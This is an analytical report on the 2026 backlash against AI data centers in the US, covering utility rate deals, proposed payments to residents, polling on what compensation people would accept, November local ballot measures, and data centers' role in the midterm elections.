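The Michigan utility DTE asked for a $474.3 million rate increase three months after regulators had granted it $242 million, and said it would pause further increases if Oracle's data center in Saline opened by 2027. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, likened this to "blackmail" and challenged both the increase and its connection to the data center, according to *Data centers #2*, a post by the Boggs Center, a Detroit activist group that opposes such projects.

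The offer makes some economic sense. If DTE has room on its grid, a huge new customer helps pay its fixed costs, and the utility can go longer without raising rates. Avoiding another increase like the one requested would save customers money. Spread evenly over DTE's roughly 2.3 million electric customers, the requested increase would come to about $17 a month each, although businesses would pay part of it.

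But the pause wouldn't lower rates, and DTE could ask for a larger increase once it ended. If the data center does lower the cost of serving everyone else, regulators can pass on the savings when they appear, without a deadline. Nessel's objection is strongest here, because the condition gives millions of people who live nowhere near Saline a reason to want the project finished quickly. The people who live beside it would get the same pause as everyone else, but only they would have to live with the construction.

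### Dividends and cash

In September the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology think tank, proposed that counties share tax revenue from data centers with residents. The idea comes from Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil money. According to the institute's *Surplus Tax Revenue from a Single Data Center Could Pay Every Household* (2026), a rural county could pay each household $4,500 to $8,900 a year without raising taxes.

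Whether a data center's taxes could cover the dividend depends on the county's tax rate. JLARC's estimates for Virginia localities, scaled up to a data center with $10 billion of equipment, imply roughly $5 million to $144 million a year in tax revenue. At $8,900 per household, that would cover about 600 to 16,000 households. A county that had already given the developer a tax abatement might have little to share. The dividend would also use money that could otherwise pay for schools or a lower tax rate, so residents wouldn't gain all of it.

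President Trump took up the idea in October but wanted the companies to pay. On October 20 he suggested that local teachers could get a payout. In a social media post the next day, he urged the companies to "MAKE DEALS" and pay the community, individuals in it, or both, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026).

In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint offered residents $10,000 each in connection with a project linked to Amazon. Some compared the offer to a bribe, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026).

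### What people say they would accept

Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters in early to mid-October what one-time payment they would accept for a data center near them. A majority said no amount would be enough. Among those who would take the money, the median amount was about $10,000 and the mean was $146,000.

The mean is so much higher than the median because a few people named very large sums. If seven people asked for $1,000, $2,500, $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $50,000 and $999,999 (the most Heatmap's survey allowed), the median, or middle answer, would be $10,000 and the mean would be about $155,500. Without the last person, the mean would be $14,750. In the real poll, at most about 15 percent of those who named a price can have entered the maximum, since a larger share would have pushed the mean above $146,000. Many of those who entered it probably meant that they would refuse any offer.

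In *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis of 2,523 survey responses, one person made an even more extreme request, for a sum with more than 300 digits, which made the overall mean meaningless. After the analyst removed everyone who wanted more than $1 billion, the mean was $21 million and the median $2,500, counting supporters as wanting nothing. Removing everyone above $1 million lowered the mean to about $98,000 and the median to $1,000. The median is the better summary, but removing the people who are hardest to persuade lowers it too.

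The median respondent among the 2,500 in Heatmap's poll refused any sum, so the poll does not show that $10,000 would win over the typical voter.

In June, the UVA National Security Institute got a more encouraging result for developers. It asked 2,642 adults who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for all local residents would lead them to say they supported it. The median answer was again $10,000, but this time it covered everyone who didn't already support the project. Twenty-two percent wanted more than $1 million. If the answers are taken literally, a $10,000 rebate would raise support from under a fifth to nearly 60 percent.

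The difference probably comes from the questions. Heatmap included refusal as an answer choice, while the Virginia researchers asked what terms people would accept. They also described a tax rebate negotiated with the local government, which sounds more respectable than cash from a developer. Neither poll involved real money, and people could name any price without having to live beside a data center.

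The price also rose with income. The median was $10,000 for households earning less than $75,000, $25,000 for those earning up to $150,000 and $50,000 for those earning more. These are fairly similar shares of income, so richer people may not object more strongly. But a flat payment would buy more support in a poor town than in a rich one. That is unlikely to reassure people who think data centers exploit ordinary people for the benefit of billionaires.

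Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, according to the institute. The largest developers could afford this, since it is 2.4 percent of the cost of a $10 billion project. For the $1.5 billion data center proposed in San Marcos, it would be 16 percent.

### Why an offer can lower support

Swiss economists found in the 1990s that offering money could make people less willing to accept an unwelcome facility. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee describe a survey of 305 residents of a region being considered for a nuclear waste repository. At first, 50.8 percent said they would accept the repository in their town. When the interviewers added that the Swiss parliament would compensate residents, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. The interviewers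 then made a higher offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call their explanation motivation crowding-out. Some residents were willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, because the country had to put it somewhere. Once there was a payment, accepting the repository looked like selling the town's safety for too little. Another possible explanation is that people took a generous offer as a sign of danger, but few respondents said they had.

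The word "bribe" in Hazle Township suggests a similar reaction, but people feel less duty to accept data centers. Half the Swiss residents would have accepted the repository without payment, while fewer than one in five Americans in the Virginia survey supported a local data center. A payment can't drive away much support where there is so little, though it could make opponents angrier or more suspicious of officials who favor the deal.

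Heatmap's article says that Trump's dividend "appears to have backfired", but its poll can't show this. The poll ended before Trump's October 21 post, and it asked people what payment they would accept, not whether an offer had changed their view. To test for a backfire, a poll would have to ask one random group about a data center with a payment and another about the same data center without one. The UVA National Security Institute has used a stronger design of this kind to study which local investments people prefer. It randomly assigned people to four conditions and measured their opinions before and after.

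### Terms that do raise support

People respond better when the offer changes the data center itself. The table shows net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed.

| Poll (2026) | Condition | Net support without it | Net support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Strategy Group, April | Clean energy instead of fossil fuels | -9 | +31 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | AI safety guardrails | -36 | +9 |
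| Third Way, published July | No water use, no electricity costs passed on | not given | +2 |

The gain was 45 points for safety guardrails and 40 for clean energy, but the groups behind both polls favor the conditions they tested. Opposition was also unusually low to begin with in Global Strategy Group's poll, where 44 percent opposed a local data center, compared with 65 percent in Change Research's survey the same month. Still, net support in Global Strategy Group's poll was 39 points with new wind and solar, but minus 18 with gas or diesel generators next to the data center and minus 21 with new coal plants. Even in rural counties with a recent fight over data centers, a majority supported one that ran on clean energy.

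Evidence on costs is weaker. In the same poll, 76 percent wanted data centers to pay the full cost of the energy and grid infrastructure they need, but people can want that and still oppose building one. Third Way came closer to testing the actual choice by asking about a data center that used no water and added nothing to bills. Only 43 percent supported it, and 41 percent were opposed. The question was about building in the respondent's state, and support would probably have been lower for a site nearby.

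The questions in these polls assume that the company will keep its word, but a real developer can't count on people believing that. In June, Third Way held an online discussion with 100 swing voters. Most were open to a data center if they believed their community would get the promised benefits, but many didn't believe it would. One said that large companies take the tax breaks "and then do not follow through with the jobs".

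## November 2026: ballot measures and the midterm elections

On November 3, voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, thirteen days after President Trump urged companies to pay the communities that host data centers. A residents' group had gathered signatures to put the ban on the ballot, as Costello and Nissley (2026) reported in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*. Dozens of other places voted on data centers the same day, and nearly all chose restrictions.

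Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election, after many of their candidates had attacked data centers. The local results are much easier to interpret than the role data centers played in that victory.

### The local votes

Miklian counted 42 questions about data centers in 39 jurisdictions across eight states. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won every one, with between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote and a median of 77.2 percent. Thirty-two of the questions were binding and ten were advisory.

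The table compares this count with one by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks the Ballotpedia count down by type.

| Type of question | Vote that restricts data centers | Miklian | Ballotpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, pauses or conditions | Yes | 26 | 26 (including Harwood) |
| Binding permissions or agreements | No | 6 | 6 |
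| Advisory, against data centers | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Advisory, for data centers | No | 7 | 7 |
| Total | | 42 | 41 |

Opponents needed a yes vote on 29 of Miklian's questions and a no vote on 13, and they won both kinds, so a habit of voting no on anything unfamiliar can't explain the results.

The binding measures varied a lot in strength. According to Bonatesta, voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Several partial bans, like Trenton's, apply only to data centers above 25 MW, so they would still allow one the size of Virginia's smaller facilities but not a large AI campus. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused to rezone four areas of residential land for industry.

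The advisory votes on data centers did not halt any projects, and some of the binding votes only added conditions. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

Only one of the measures Bonatesta lists was mainly about money. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax incentives. None of the measures could do much about electricity bills. A data center that Trenton, Ohio, turns away could still raise bills in Trenton if the developer builds it elsewhere in the PJM grid region.

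### Harwood and the difference between the counts

CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). All three news and election organizations reported one industry win, in Harwood, a town of about 940 people, while Miklian reported none.

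Miklian included only questions specifically about data centers. Harwood's measure covered large industrial projects in general, which is probably why it isn't in Miklian's count. Without it, Ballotpedia's list would have 40 measures, so Miklian must have included at least two that Ballotpedia didn't.

Without North Dakota, there would still be nine states, one more than Miklian counts. The other missing state may be Wisconsin, where Janesville voted to require public approval for any project costing over $450 million on one site. A company had proposed a data center there, but the rule depends on the cost. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), another tracker, would count a measure like this if it was written to stop a data center. The totals differ because of choices like these, but none of them changes the overall result much.

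A ballot measure in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It lost by 325 votes to 105, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The vote was about these requirements more than about data centers themselves. The measure wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data center for which the city had already rezoned 320 acres in September 2025.

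Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, rejected the idea that it was a simple referendum on data centers. The measure's supporters said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Some people may have voted no because they liked the data center, and others because they didn't want extra rules for every factory.

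### Republican towns and Democratic towns

Miklian matched 38 of the 39 jurisdictions to their 2024 presidential results. Donald Trump had carried 29 of them and Kamala Harris nine, and the restrictive side won in all 38.

Two Ohio towns with very different politics supported limits on data centers by similar margins. In Trenton, where Trump received 77.0 percent of the two-party vote, 79.7 percent voted for the ban. In Granville, where Harris received 64.7 percent, 82.4 percent voted for restrictions.

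The 79.7 percent vote for the ban in Trenton required many Republican votes. If the same people voted in both years and every Harris voter supported the ban, Harris voters would account for 23 percentage points, and the other 56.7 would have to come from about 74 percent of Trump voters. The same calculation for Granville shows that at least about half of Trump voters supported the ban there. These figures are rough because turnout changes between elections, but they fit the polls in which most Republicans opposed a local data center.

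Of the 38 places, 29 lean Republican, probably more because of where developers want to build than because Republicans are especially hostile to data centers. The count also reflects the large number of votes held in small Ohio towns.

### Why these places aren't typical

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Residents can put an initiative on the ballot only if their state or city allows it and enough people are willing to collect signatures. Those people usually have some reason to worry about a data center, so towns without such concerns rarely hold a vote.

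Organizers also choose where to put their effort. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the group Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and that all ten passed. The group probably preferred places where it could win.

This selection may not have inflated the results much, though. In 2026 polls, 62 to 81 percent of respondents who took a side opposed a local data center, and the median ballot result of 77.2 percent is toward the upper end of that range. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to Trapnell. That suggests the Ohio towns that voted were only somewhat more hostile than the rest of the state, although a temporary ban is milder than most of the measures they approved.

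### The campaign for Congress and governor

Candidates of both parties had to deal with voters' resentment, according to News From The States' *'We don't want it'* (2026). The article reported from Springdale, Pennsylvania, where a developer wanted to build a data center about 100 feet from a row of houses. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 for AI skeptics to 5 for AI boosters. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on the four other AI topics it scored, including safety and jobs.

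In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran ads calling the Republican senator, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". The ads portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about a data center than about living expenses. Newsweek reported that Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. Andrews won in one of the biggest upsets of the night. Because the ads combined data centers, living costs and loyalty to Trump, the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

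Ohio's Senate race was more directly about data centers. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, made them central to his campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Build American AI, part of a network of pro-industry groups, spent heavily in the state. Brown won, but the statewide result doesn't show how many voters in towns like Trenton supported both a data center ban and Husted.

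In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, froze grid approvals for data centers but still lost to his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa. She had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Abbott might have lost by more without the freeze. Both candidates offered some limits on data centers, so the issue gave voters who wanted limits less reason to prefer one over the other.

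The argument in Texas was partly about taxes. James Talarico, a Democrat who won a Senate seat there, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The watchdog group Good Jobs First expects the exemption to cost close to $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that "data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down" and that rural counties connected the exemption with school closures.

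### Did data centers help the Democrats win?

Heatmap wrote that Democrats had "trounced" Republicans on a message "heavy on attacks against data centers". In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also attributes Democratic victories partly to anger about data centers. Mansoor (2026) goes further in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, describing the vote as a fight against "tech oligarchs".

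Hashim (2026) disagrees in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI newsletter Transformer. Hashim accepts that AI played a role but thinks it decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Ruddock, who is much more critical of the industry, also says that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and lists grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' concerns.

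Heatmap and Hashim could both be right, because a party can talk a lot about something that changes few votes. The size of the victory favors Hashim, since a swing that large needs causes that affect the whole country. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that by November 6, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. The billionaire message that Blue Rose Research tested gained a candidate only 0.6 points, enough to decide a very close race but not to produce a landslide.

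Aronoff cites the Democrats' unexpected win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign that data centers mattered. The district is a sensible place to look because it includes Vineland, with its noisy data center. But Democrats won unexpectedly in many places that year, so the claim needs evidence that the district moved further toward them than similar districts without a data center fight.

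Newsweek's evidence has the same weakness. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were AI boosters. That means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If the proportion was the same, being a booster made no difference. The article also says that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. It reaches 60 percent only by adding Graham, whom it included because he took the industry's money.

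No exit poll or post-election study seems to have separated anger about data centers from anger about the cost of living. That would be hard because candidates and voters often mentioned the two together. Michigan's new Democratic senator, Abdul El-Sayed, presented data centers as part of a wider affordability problem. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time" he knocked on their doors. For now, Hashim's judgment seems more accurate for Congress, though data centers may have mattered more in some state races.

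The most likely example is again Georgia's Public Service Commission. Democrats kept the two seats they had won in 2025 and added another, giving them control of the five-member commission for the first time since 1996.

### Since the vote

The Georgia result may also do more to hold down electricity bills than any local ban, because the commission sets rates. The next governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for statewide pauses on data center construction. Pingree's predecessor vetoed a moratorium. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas and Ohio, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

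The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity, Hashim reported. That warning may overestimate the power of the new governors of Texas and Georgia. Democrats won the Texas House, but Ballotpedia did not list either state's senate among the chambers that changed hands. Both governors will probably need Republican votes to pass a moratorium, although some Republicans have also supported pauses.

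Elon Musk, who runs a rocket company as well as data centers, responded that "data centers in space [are] looking pretty appealing right now." Heatmap concluded that the elections gave reason to doubt that paying residents works. The result is weak evidence on that question, because Trump had taken up the idea only two weeks earlier and few voters had received an actual offer.

The outgoing Congress passed the law that Trump signed on December 3 to keep data center costs off other customers' bills. The next Congress will be less friendly to the industry. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

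Hashim thinks a national moratorium on data centers might come up for discussion. It would be very hard to pass. With 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, Democrats would need six Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

More local votes are scheduled for December. On December 1, Clarksville, Arkansas, will hold two referendums on up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, after residents collected 425 signatures for each, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Under the plan, the project's owners would make agreed payments in place of taxes. Hollis, Maine, will vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium. The proposal originally covered only data centers of at least 25,000 square feet, but on November 4, the day after the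 election, the town's select board lowered the minimum to 2,500 square feet. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on banning data centers that use 25 MW or more.
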